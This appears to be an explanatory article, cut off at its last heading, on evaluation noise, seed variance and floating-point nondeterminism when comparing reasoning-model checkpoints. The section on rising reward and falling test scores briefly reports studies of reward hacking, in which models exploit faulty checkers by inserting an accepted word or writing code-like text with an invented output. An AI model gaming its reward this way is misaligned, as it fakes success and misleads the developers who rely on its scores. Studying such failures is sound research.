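# Evaluation noise and seed variance in comparing reasoning-model checkpoints

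## What is being compared when one checkpoint is judged worse than another?

Evaluation noise is variation in a model's test score that occurs without any change in the model. It causes the most trouble when the differences of interest are small and the tests are short, as they are when developers compare checkpoints, the copies of a model saved at successive steps of a training run. If a newer checkpoint scores lower than an older one, the model may have got worse, or the difference may be noise.

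### Training and testing a reasoning model

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, normally drawing each token at random from probabilities it computes from the text so far. A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long chain of intermediate steps, often thousands of tokens, before it answers. One different draw early in the chain can lead to a different method and a different result, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next.

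Much of a reasoning model's skill comes from reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning models, describes a typical version. At each training step, the model attempts 32 questions, 16 times each. A program gives each attempt an accuracy reward if the final answer is right and a format reward if the reasoning is inside the required tags. For each question, the algorithm subtracts the mean reward of the 16 attempts from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the 16 rewards. If 4 attempts earn 1 and the other 12 earn 0, the results are about +1.7 for the 4 and −0.6 for the 12. The algorithm then updates the model's weights to make text like the 4 successful attempts more likely and text like the other 12 less likely. The training reward is the score that this process pushes up, computed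 on the training tasks.

Developers test checkpoints on tasks not used in training to find out whether the model is improving more generally. A score on these tasks is called a held-out metric. The evaluation harness is the software that prompts the model, samples its responses, extracts the final answer from each and scores it. Testing uses compute that could go to training, so developers test at intervals. For example, *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) logged the reward at every step but ran the held-out test every five steps. Its test sets held between 58 and 129 problems, so a one-point change meant a difference of one or two problems.

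Many reasoning benchmarks are smaller still. AIME, an American school mathematics competition, has 30 questions a year, so each question is worth 3.3 percentage points. Lambert says in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from his course on post-training, that developers use benchmark scores to make decisions, including which checkpoint to ship.

### Why the reward can rise while the test score falls

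The training reward measures success on particular tasks, in one answer format, as judged by one checker. A model can improve on that measure while getting worse at something else.

The simplest case is overfitting, where the model learns features of the training tasks that do not carry over to new ones. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports a run on programs with machine-checked proofs in which the held-out reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581 at step 430, then ended at 0.539, while the training reward reached 0.752. The researchers took this as a sign of overfitting, which is plausible given the size of the final gap between training and held-out reward. The fall from the peak is weaker evidence. The peak was the highest of more than eighty noisy readings, each from a single answer per problem, and the highest of many such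 readings tends to be a lucky one, so even a run that isn't overfitting can easily finish below its best reading.

A faulty checker can also reward a model while its true accuracy stalls or falls. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained small models on decimal arithmetic using checkers with known, deliberate errors, and tracked true accuracy alongside the reward. One checker accepted any response containing the word "python". The model learned to write code-like text with an invented output, and its true accuracy fell almost to zero. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of mostly sound reasoning, and accuracy stalled without collapsing. The drop can also be much smaller. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a lenient checker's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667 on 96 test items.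 A team tracking only the held-out score would have seen a drop of about six items.

Researchers call this reward overoptimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one large reward model (a network that scores responses) in place of human judges, trained other reward models to imitate it, and optimized language models against the imitations. At first, the scores from both the imitation and the original model rose. With further optimization, the language model increasingly exploited the imitation's errors, and the original model's score peaked and then fell. DeepSeek's developers avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because of this weakness, but a rule-based checker is an imperfect proxy too, as the "python" case shows.

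A higher average reward can also come from correct formatting rather than more correct answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), one reward scheme gave 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, while another rewarded only exact matches. Early in training, the first averaged a reward of 0.113 and the second 0.045, although both produced almost the same share of exact matches.

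The reverse problem concerns format validity, the share of responses whose final answer the scorer can read in the required form. In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) trained a model to put its answer in a box, then asked it to put the answer after four hash marks instead. Before training, the model had followed this request 95% of the time. After training, that rate fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five runs. A test that asked for boxed answers would have missed the loss. In the training experiments of *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025), instruction-following more broadly also fell slightly but consistently while reasoning improved.

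Chang and colleagues split a score from a format-specific scorer into two factors:

score = (share of responses with a readable answer) × (share of those answers that are correct)

Suppose 80% of answers are readable and 75% of the readable ones are correct, which gives a score of 60%. If readability drops to 60% and nothing else changes, the score drops to 45%. That is a real regression for anyone who needs the format, but it needs a different fix than a loss of mathematical ability would.

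### The decision and its two errors

Suppose a checkpoint at step 400 answers 16 of 30 AIME questions correctly, and the checkpoint at step 450 answers 14. The held-out score has dropped by 6.7 percentage points while the training reward has gone up. The team can continue training and wait for the next evaluation, or test both checkpoints again, which takes some compute and time. It can also roll back to step 400 and discard the later training, or pause the run and look for a fault.

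Some teams may prefer to set a pause rule beforehand, which stops the run for examination when held-out metrics meet a stated condition. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, treat this as a detection problem in which a scheduler uses held-out scores to separate failing runs from healthy ones. Their rule, tested in simulation, ends a preference-training run after two consecutive declines and keeps the best checkpoint.

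Any such rule can fail in two ways. A false pause happens when noise triggers a pause in a run that has not got worse. Expensive hardware sits idle, engineers search for a nonexistent fault, and a rollback throws away useful training. After enough false alarms, the team will also start to ignore the rule. A missed regression is a real fall in ability that the rule does not detect. The compute spent after the model's peak is then largely wasted, later stages of training start from a damaged model, and the team may release a checkpoint worse than one it already had.

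False pauses are easier to notice afterwards than missed regressions, because someone investigates and finds nothing. A team that adjusts its rule based on the mistakes it remembers will therefore probably drift towards pausing too rarely. For a given test, requiring a larger drop before pausing causes fewer false pauses but more missed regressions. Lowering both error rates takes better information, such as more questions, more answers per question or a more precise method of comparison.

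### Scores, sampling settings and measures of spread

On a 30-question benchmark, a hypothetical checkpoint always solves ten questions, solves another ten on half of its attempts, and never solves the remaining ten.

Its *pass@1* is the probability that one sampled answer is correct, averaged over the questions. Here that is (10 + 5 + 0)/30, or 50%. Developers can't observe this number directly, so they estimate it with *avg@k*, the average score over k sampled answers per question. If k = 4 and 63 of the 120 answers are correct, avg@4 is 52.5%.

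*Pass@k* is the share of questions for which at least one of k answers is correct. A question that the checkpoint solves half the time yields at least one success in four attempts with probability 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%, so the expected pass@4 is about 65%. The usual estimator comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). For each question the tester samples n answers, at least k of them, counts the c correct ones, and computes

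1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With n = 10, c = 3 and k = 2 this gives 53%. Putting the observed 30% success rate straight into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives 51%, and that shortcut is too low on average.

Several settings affect how a model randomly draws tokens. *Temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. If two candidates have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, they have 94% and 6% at temperature 0.5, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the first. *Top-p* removes unlikely tokens before the draw by keeping the smallest set of top candidates whose probabilities add up to at least p. If the candidates have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 7% and 3%, a top-p of 0.95 removes only the last. A *seed* is the number that starts the random-number generator. The invented checkpoint might get 14 questions right with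 evaluation seed 1 and 17 with evaluation seed 2. A training seed fixes random choices during training, such as the order of the data, so two training seeds produce two different models.

The *standard deviation* measures how widely numbers spread around their mean. Five tests of the invented checkpoint that give 13, 14, 15, 16 and 17 correct answers have a standard deviation of 1.6 questions, or 5.3 points.

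The *standard error* is the standard deviation of an estimate, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary if someone repeated the whole measurement. For one right-or-wrong answer per question, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed score and n is the number of questions. A score of 15 out of 30 has a standard error of 9.1 percentage points. A *95% confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, here from 32% to 68%. If the measurement were repeated many times, about 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true value, although the approximation is rough for so few questions.

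The standard error of 9.1 points is larger than the 5.3 points from retesting because Miller's formula treats the 30 questions as a random draw from a much larger supply. It includes both prediction noise, which comes from the model answering the same question differently on different attempts, and data noise, which comes from which of many equally suitable questions are in the benchmark. For the invented checkpoint these are about 5.3 and 7.5 points, and they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The 5.3-point figure applies if a team wants to know the checkpoint's score on these 30 problems, and the 9.1-point figure applies if it wants to know the checkpoint's skill at problems of this kind.

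### Where a score difference can come from

When the checkpoint at step 450 scores two questions lower than the one at step 400, any mixture of the following may be responsible.

- A real change in the model. Fifty updates have altered the weights and may have lowered its chance of solving some questions.
- Sampling of answers. The draws went better for one checkpoint than for the other. Further samples average this out.
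- Choice of questions. The newer checkpoint may be weaker on these 30 problems and no weaker on others like them. Further samples on the same problems do not help with this. Part of the data noise cancels in a paired comparison, which sets the two checkpoints side by side question by question. It would show, say, that the newer one lost five questions and gained three.
- Evaluation settings. Temperature, top-p, the wording of the prompt, the limit on response length and the rule for extracting answers all affect the score. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, add the software framework to the list. If a setting changed between the two tests, the scores are not comparable.
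- Numerical effects of hardware. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. The type of processor and the number of requests in a batch can change that order. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can decide which one the model writes, and the rest of the chain follows from it.
- Randomness of training. The weights at step 450 depend on the order of the data and on the answers that the model happened to sample while learning. A second run of the same recipe might show no drop at that step. In the experiment of Chang and colleagues, the fifth training run used the same recipe as the four that lost the hash-mark format, and it got slightly better at it.

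## How far does a score move when the same checkpoint is tested again?

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models, six with 1.5 billion parameters and three with 7 billion, 20 times each on three sets of mathematics problems: AIME'24 (30 questions), AMC'23 (40) and MATH500 (500). They changed only the evaluation seed between runs. Every run used a temperature of 0.8, a top-p of 0.9, the same software and the same type of GPU.

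A model's score varied across seeds by as much as 15 percentage points on AIME'24, which is four or five questions, and by as much as 13 points on AMC'23. The improvements that researchers measured in recently published 1.5B models were all within the chance variation in scores of their shared starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

The paper reports inconsistent standard deviations. In its discussion of the 20-seed experiment, they are 5 to 15 points. In a later table, based on ten runs per model on AIME and AMC and three on MATH500, they are mostly 2 to 9 points on AIME and AMC and mostly under 2 on MATH500. The researchers tuned the sampling settings for each model only in the later test, but tuning is unlikely to explain the gap.

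The smaller figures are more believable. With one answer per question, a score varies most when the model has a 50% chance of getting each question right. On 30 questions, that gives a standard deviation of 9.1 points, so sampling alone can't produce a standard deviation of 15. On MATH500 the maximum is 2.2 points, so even 5 is too high. The 15 is probably the gap between a model's best and worst runs. In 20 draws from a normal distribution, that gap averages about 3.7 standard deviations, so a gap of 15 points would correspond to a standard deviation of about 4.

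One AIME run of a small reasoning model probably has a standard deviation of around 5 points, and the best and worst of 20 runs can easily differ by 15 points. Two MATH500 entries in the later table, 5.5 and 6.5 points, are above the ceiling for variation from answer sampling, so something else probably changed or went wrong in those runs.

### How much noise sampling should produce

Suppose the model answers each of N questions once and solves question i with probability pᵢ. If the answers are independent, the variance of the score is

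[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + … + p_N(1 − p_N)] / N²

If a model has the same chance p of answering each of N questions correctly, the variance of its score is p(1 − p)/N. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 28.7% on AIME'24 over the ten runs of Hochlehnert and colleagues. With p = 0.287 and N = 30, the standard deviation should be √(0.287 × 0.713 / 30), or 8.3 points, but they observed 4.8 points.

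The formula overestimates the noise because questions differ in difficulty. A question that the model always solves, or never solves, contributes no noise. The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) equals p(1 − p) minus the variance of the pᵢ, where p is now the mean of the pᵢ, so for a given p, the more the questions differ, the less the score moves between runs.

To put a number on the reduction, one has to assume something about how the pᵢ are spread. A convenient choice is the Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution. It has mean p and is U-shaped, so the model solves most questions either nearly always or nearly never. Its variance is p(1 − p)/2, which leaves exactly half of the original noise:

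variance of one run = p(1 − p) / (2N)

For the same model this gives 8.3/√2, or 5.8 points. That is closer to the observed 4.8, but ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The 95% confidence interval around 4.8 is about 3.3 to 8.8, which includes both predictions.

Across the table's ten models in the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B family, counting the original, the typical standard deviation on AIME'24 is 5.4 points. The equal-difficulty formula predicts 8.4 points and the halved version predicts 6.0. Pooling the models gives a hundred runs, enough to rule out equal difficulty, and the result fits the halved version reasonably well.

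In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) also provide direct evidence that difficulty is U-shaped. They sampled 32 answers per question from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, on a longer version of AMC'23 with 83 questions. The model never solved 10 of the questions and solved 48 others over three quarters of the time, averaging 98.6% on those 48. The remaining 25 lay in between. When the researchers sampled again with a new seed, the 10 unsolved questions stayed at zero and the 48 easy ones averaged 97.7%. Nearly all of the noise came from the 25 in the middle, and the variance of a single run works out at less than a third of p(1 − p)/N. The Beta assumption may therefore overstate the noise a little.

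### What repeated sampling does to the noise

Averaging k independent answers per question divides the variance by k, and so the standard deviation by √k. A standard deviation of 4.8 points with one answer per question falls to 3.4 with two, 1.5 with ten and 0.85 with 32.

Hochlehnert and colleagues resampled from their AIME'24 runs and found that averages of one or two runs varied widely, while averages of ten varied much less. They recommend at least ten runs on small benchmarks. The variation shrinks gradually as runs are added, with no threshold at ten, and the noise that remains can still hide the differences that developers care about. For example, Open-RS2, a version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B trained further with reinforcement learning, averaged 31.3% on AIME'24 over ten runs, against 28.7% for the original. The lead of 2.6 points is smaller than its standard error of about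 2.9.

Three later studies retested fixed checkpoints with several answers per question, which allows a better check of the formula.

Gkountouras and colleagues tested three checkpoints on AIME'24 under three evaluation seeds, with 32 answers per question for each seed. The standard deviations of avg@32 across seeds were 0.8, 1.2 and 0.7 points, close to the 0.85 expected from the single-run figure. On the 83 AMC questions, the standard deviations were 0.8 and 0.2 points for the two checkpoints tested.

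The researchers treat differences of a point or less on a 30-question set as noise. That threshold looks too low, because one of their checkpoints scored 46.5% under one seed and 44.2% under another, a difference of 2.3 points. A difference between two scores contains the noise of both, so its standard deviation is about 1.4 times that of either score.

Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Think-Critique*, sampled 128 answers per question from one 1.5B checkpoint and split them into 16 groups of eight, each equivalent to an independent avg@8 test. The 16 scores averaged 27.7% on AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points, and 62.3% on the 83 AMC questions, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. The researchers' original AMC score, from eight answers per question, was 60.5%, about two standard deviations below that average. An error of that size should be uncommon, but a team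 that runs dozens of evaluations will get a few.

Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, averaged results over four competition sets of 30 questions each, again with eight answers per question. Under three evaluation seeds, Qwen3-1.7B scored 34.0%, 35.1% and 35.3%, and OLMo-3-7B-Think scored 63.5%, 62.2% and 63.1%. For both models, the highest and lowest scores were 1.4 points apart, calculated from unrounded scores.

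The table compares these measurements with the two formulas. All figures are standard deviations in percentage points. When a row covers several checkpoints, the observed figure is the root mean square of their standard deviations.

| Test | Questions × answers each | Predicted, equal difficulty | Predicted, halved variance | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hochlehnert and colleagues, AIME'24, ten models | 30 × 1 | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
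| Xu and colleagues, AIME'24 | 30 × 8 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Xu and colleagues, AMC'23 | 83 × 8 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Gkountouras and colleagues, AIME'24, three checkpoints | 30 × 32 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Gkountouras and colleagues, AMC'23, two checkpoints | 83 × 32 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Li and colleagues, four sets, two models | 120 × 8 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The observed noise is often somewhat below the halved prediction and never meaningfully above it. Some of the observed values come from only three seeds per checkpoint, so the exact ratios mean little. Still, √(p(1 − p)/(2Nk)) seems to be a good and slightly cautious estimate of prediction noise for small reasoning models on mathematics, and a team can compute it before running any test.

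### Why pass@8 moves more than avg@8

Pass@8 is much noisier than avg@8, even when both are computed from the same answers. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation on AIME'24 was 5.5 points for pass@8 and 2.0 for avg@8. In Li and colleagues' study, avg@8 for Qwen3-1.7B varied by 1.4 points over the three seeds, while pass@8 was 59.2%, 55.0% and 61.7%. The last two pass@8 scores correspond to 66 and 74 of the 120 questions being solved at least once.

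If a model solves a question on 8% of its attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts is 1 − 0.92⁸, or 49%. The question's pass@8 score is therefore either 0 or 100, with nearly equal probability, and has a standard deviation of 50 points. Its avg@8 score has a standard deviation of only 9.6 points, because each correct answer counts for an eighth of the score. Hard benchmarks contain many questions like this.

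The difference is smaller for a model with fewer questions near that edge. Across three seeds, OLMo-3-7B-Think's scores varied by 2.5 points on pass@8 and 1.4 points on avg@8, though three seeds are too few to measure either range well.

This noise can change which of two checkpoints scores higher. Li and colleagues also tested versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think after self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that has seen the solution guides the model's training. On pass@8, one of these versions scored 0.8 points higher than the original model under the first evaluation seed, 2.5 points lower under the second and the same under the third. On avg@8 it scored lower under every seed, by about 4.5 points under the first and third. Someone monitoring pass@8 with the first seed would have missed this regression.

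Teams that need pass@8 can reduce its noise by sampling many more than eight answers per question and applying the standard estimator, which in effect averages over every group of eight among those answers.

### Repeats that are copies

All of this assumes the repeated answers are independent. If the software reuses the same random seed for each repeat, it draws the same random numbers, and the model tends to give the same answer.

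In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested four DeepSeek-R1-Distill models of 1.5B to 32B parameters. They picked 16 seeds at random. With each seed, they ran AIME'24, AIME'25 and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, 16 times each. This made 48 series of repeats per model. For the 1.5B model, the result did not change after the first run in 37 of the 48 series, and it did not change after the second run in the other 11. The 7B model behaved similarly.

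The researchers took this as a sign of stability and chose 16 repeats to balance stability against cost. It is more likely that most of the repeats were copies. An average of 16 copies is as noisy as a single run, around 5 points on AIME, even though the copies show no spread. A team that assumed the repeats were independent would expect a standard error of 1.2 points, about a quarter of the actual figure.

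A team can't count on a fixed seed to reproduce results exactly. With the same seed, the 14B model's result kept changing until the sixteenth run in 44 of 48 series, possibly because of rounding differences in the hardware.

Zhu and colleagues found that scores varied between seeds far more than they had expected, and that with certain seeds a smaller model matched or beat a larger one. They concluded that the seed is a critical variable. But if each seed provides about as much information as one run, swings of this size are ordinary single-run noise. There is no reason to expect a seed that gives one model an advantage on these questions to do the same on others.

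Scores varied much less when the software chose a new seed for every answer, as Zhu and colleagues recommend. When they sampled 64 answers per question and repeated the whole test with identical settings, the two scores differed by 0 to 1.4 points across four models and three benchmarks. They also tried smaller samples, and with 32 answers per question the score generally differed from the 64-answer result by only about one point. This difference was largest for the 1.5B model and smaller on GPQA Diamond, which has more questions.

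The 64-sample tests agree somewhat more closely than independent sampling would predict. Two such results on AIME should typically differ by 0.5 to 1 point, and only about one pair in 25 should agree to the first decimal. Four of the eight AIME pairs matched that closely, both pairs for the 1.5B model and both for the 32B, so some of the reruns may have shared random draws. The table by Gkountouras and colleagues is probably a better guide to how far a well-sampled score moves.

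A fixed seed is fine as long as the software still generates different answers to each question. Gkountouras and colleagues also start each test from a fixed seed, but their software then generates 32 different answers per question. If those had been copies, the AIME scores would have moved by about five points between seeds instead of one. Copies can be detected without a second test, because pass@k equals avg@k when all k answers to each question are the same. If the answers differ, pass@k should be clearly higher than avg@k on a benchmark of mixed difficulty.

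### What one run can get wrong

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) examined how repeated runs affect rankings. It tested one model with ten reasoning strategies, such as sampling several solutions and taking a vote, and 12 models with the same simple prompt. Each configuration was run 30 times on six tasks, including arithmetic puzzles, programming, science problems and sonnet writing. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the best strategy beat its nearest rival in only 77% of head-to-head runs, and the best model beat its nearest rival in 88%.

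If two checkpoints truly differ by one standard deviation of a single run, about 5 points on AIME, a team that runs each once and picks the higher scorer will choose the better one about 76% of the time.

Potatmitis and colleagues also split the variance of individual results into its sources. Differences between whole repeats accounted for only 1.2% of it when they varied the strategy and 0.6% when they varied the model. These shares cover only shifts that affect a whole run together, so they don't show that retesting hardly matters. Random variation in individual answers is in the unexplained remainder, which was about a quarter of the total. The small shares do suggest that scores within a run don't rise or fall together, which is what the formula assumes when it treats answers as independent.

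In the cases they tested, lowering the temperature to zero left the spread between runs about as wide as before, even though many people would blame temperature for the noise.

### Larger benchmarks

Prediction noise depends on the total number of answers, N × k. One pass over 300 questions is about as noisy as ten passes over 30 questions with a similar mix of difficulties, and takes about as much compute. The larger set also reduces data noise.

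*Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) evaluated four models of 4B to 27B parameters on five benchmarks, using 300 questions from each of four and all 254 from the fifth. Every combination of model, benchmark and method was run five times at temperature 1. The standard deviations across runs were mostly 2 points or less, with a few as high as 2.5. This is consistent with the halved formula, which gives 1.9 points for a score of 70% on 300 questions. The MATH500 results of Hochlehnert and colleagues are also consistent with the formula, which gives 1.1 points at a score of 85%. Most of their standard deviations are near or below that, though each comes from only three runs.

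A single run on several hundred questions usually scores within 2 to 4 points of the checkpoint's average. One run is therefore enough to notice a collapse in the score, but not to identify a two-point decline.

### Where small test sets still matter

The strongest models now answer almost all AIME questions correctly, so the benchmark is less useful for tracking their progress. Even some small models score high. Li and colleagues found that Falcon-H1R-7B averaged about 89% over the four competition sets before any self-distillation. Noise is smaller when scores are close to 100%. For one run over 30 questions, the halved formula gives 2.8 points at a true score of 95%, compared with 6.5 at 50%. A large drop from 95% would still be noticeable, but further improvement would be hard to detect because so little room remains.

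Other small open models still score in the range where the noise is largest. Most of the checkpoints discussed above have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters and score between 25% and 65% on competition mathematics. Researchers who train such models still rely on AIME and similar test sets, often sampling eight or fewer answers per question.

The problem also remains for agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools. Each task needs an environment and a reliable way to check the outcome, and a single attempt can take a long time. Developers therefore often have fewer than 100 tasks, as in the smallest test set of the study on provably correct code mentioned earlier. With 60 tasks and a success rate of 50%, the halved formula gives 4.6 points for one run and 2.3 for the average of four.

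These figures for agents are less certain than those for mathematics, because almost all repeat measurements come from questions with short, checkable answers, and the difficulty of agent tasks may be spread differently. Agent tasks can also fail together, for example when a shared server is slow during one run. Averaging over the tasks in that run does not remove such correlated errors.

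## Does setting the temperature to zero remove the noise?

In practice, a model's answers still change between runs at temperature 0, even though it always writes its most probable token (greedy decoding). Many researchers test at this setting with one answer per question because, with no random draw, the same checkpoint should give the same answer every time. In *ReasonBENCH*, for instance, Potamitis and colleagues found that setting the temperature to 0 left the spread between runs about the same.

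### How a rounding error becomes a different answer

Before generating each token, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most probable. Each logit depends on many long sums, and rounding makes the result of each sum depend on the order of addition.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Token A's logit is 1.00 plus four terms of 0.004, and token B's logit is 1.01. If the computer starts from 1.00, the first addition gives 1.004, which rounds back to 1.00, and the other three small terms are lost in the same way. Token B then has the higher logit, 1.01 to 1.00. If the computer adds the small terms first, they sum to 0.016, and the total of 1.016 rounds to 1.02, so token A has the higher logit.

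Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit number format in which the numbers between 1 and 2 are 0.0078 apart. FP16, also a 16-bit format, has a spacing of 0.001 there but covers a smaller range of values. FP32 uses 32 bits and has a spacing of about 0.0000001. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, the total is 1.0078 if the two small numbers are added first and exactly 1 if one of them is added last. In FP32, both orders give the same result.

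A GPU splits a long sum into parts, adds up the parts on different cores and combines the subtotals, so the order of addition depends on the split. Evaluation software processes questions in batches, and when a batch is small, the GPU may divide each sum among more cores to keep them busy. Different GPU types use different routines, and spreading a model over four GPUs instead of two also changes the split.

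Yuan and colleagues attribute the changes partly to the unpredictable order in which parallel threads finish. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Its researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got bitwise identical results. They add that generating text with a language model normally involves no operation whose result depends on thread timing. They attribute the variation mainly to batch size, which changes with the number of requests a server is handling. This explanation is more convincing, and it means a team can remove the variation by controlling the order of addition.

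Rounding matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues recorded one case in which the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the two answers continued from different words.

Few tokens flip in this way, but many answers contain at least one flip. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared the greedy answers of a model with 0.5 billion parameters when it processed questions alone and in batches of 32. About one token in 150 flipped. The answers averaged 119 tokens, and 53.8% of them differed somewhere, roughly as expected if flips were independent. At that rate, a reasoning chain of 1,000 tokens would almost never stay the same.

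Larger models have the same problem. Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

### How far greedy scores move

In a paper first circulated as *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan and colleagues tested two reasoning models and two ordinary instruction-following models with greedy decoding. They used 12 configurations, covering every combination of GPU type (L40S or A100), GPU count (2 or 4) and batch size (8, 16 or 32), and repeated the tests in each number format. The table gives the standard deviation of the score across the 12 configurations, in percentage points.

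| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

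The largest figure, which the paper's abstract gives as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst scores is larger.

For the reasoning models, changing the hardware or batch size under greedy decoding moves the score about as much as changing the seed of a sampled test. The four 16-bit results on AIME'24 have a root mean square of 6.6 points, while the halved-variance formula gives 6.5 points for a single sampled run at a score of 50%. On MATH500, the corresponding figures are 1.2 and about 1.1 points.

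Response length also varied across configurations. On AIME'24 in BF16, the standard deviation of the 7B model's answer length for each question averaged 9,189 tokens, compared with 211 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In FP32, it was zero for the 7B model. If answer lengths vary independently between questions, the 7B model's average length over all 30 would still have a standard deviation of about 1,700 tokens in BF16. A team that treats a change in response length as a warning sign needs to allow for this variation.

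Reasoning models are more sensitive partly because their answers are longer. In talk slides about the work, Yuan and colleagues add that these models have more near-ties, and suggest that reinforcement learning preserves them because varied answers help a model find rewards. That explanation is untested, but in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) did find near-ties 1.7 times as often in reasoning models as in instruction-following models of the same size.

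### Does rounding add noise to sampled scores?

Yuan and colleagues also tested six configurations at temperature 0.7. For the 7B reasoning model on AIME'24 in BF16, the standard deviation across configurations was 1.7 points with 16 answers per question and 0.4 with 64. In FP32, it was 1.2 points with 16 answers and 0.7 with 64. They attribute most of this spread to limited numerical precision, which in their view adds to the usual sampling noise.

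That conclusion looks wrong. The halved-variance formula predicts 1.6 and 0.8 points from sampling alone, so there is no sign of a separate hardware effect. Rounding seems to act like a change of seed, changing the answers without widening the spread. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are consistent with this. With 16 answers per question, it scored exactly 11.46% in all six FP32 configurations, presumably because the same random draws led to the same answers. In BF16 its scores ranged from 9.4% to 11.3%, a spread no larger than fresh draws would produce.

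A standard error computed from independently sampled answers therefore covers most of this rounding noise, but not a shift in the average caused by changing the software or computing cluster.

### Partial remedies

Running everything in FP32 nearly eliminates the variation, but Yuan and colleagues report that it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each to 32 bits just before use, which takes 34% less memory than full FP32. With LayerCast, the 7B model's greedy score on AIME'24 was the same in all six configurations.

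Du and colleagues looked for a remedy with less overhead. They compared BF16 and FP16 on the same hardware. Each format gave repeatable answers, but the answers differed between formats on 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and task. Their remedy recomputes the model's final layer in FP32 whenever the top two logits are within 0.001 of each other, which happens at about 1% of steps. For the models that benefited most, the share of identical answers rose by 22 to 36 percentage points, and generation took less than 4% longer. Other models gained 10 points or less, and some gained nothing.

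The remedy also stopped working at batch sizes of 8 and above, because errors from earlier layers then dominated. It is therefore a poor fit for checkpoint evaluation, where large batches save time. Applying the FP32 step to every token did slightly worse than applying it only to near-ties and took about 2.5 times as long as ordinary generation.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to reduce near-ties in training by penalizing small gaps between the top two logits. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, flips fell by 35%, and the share of answers that differed fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. At that penalty strength, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, fell from 35.9% to 33.1%. Weaker penalties reduced accuracy less but also removed fewer flips. The remaining flips occurred at the same size of gap as before, so the method does not make a model deterministic. The researchers trained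 only very small models, and a developer is unlikely to want to alter a checkpoint just to make it easier to measure.

### Deterministic inference

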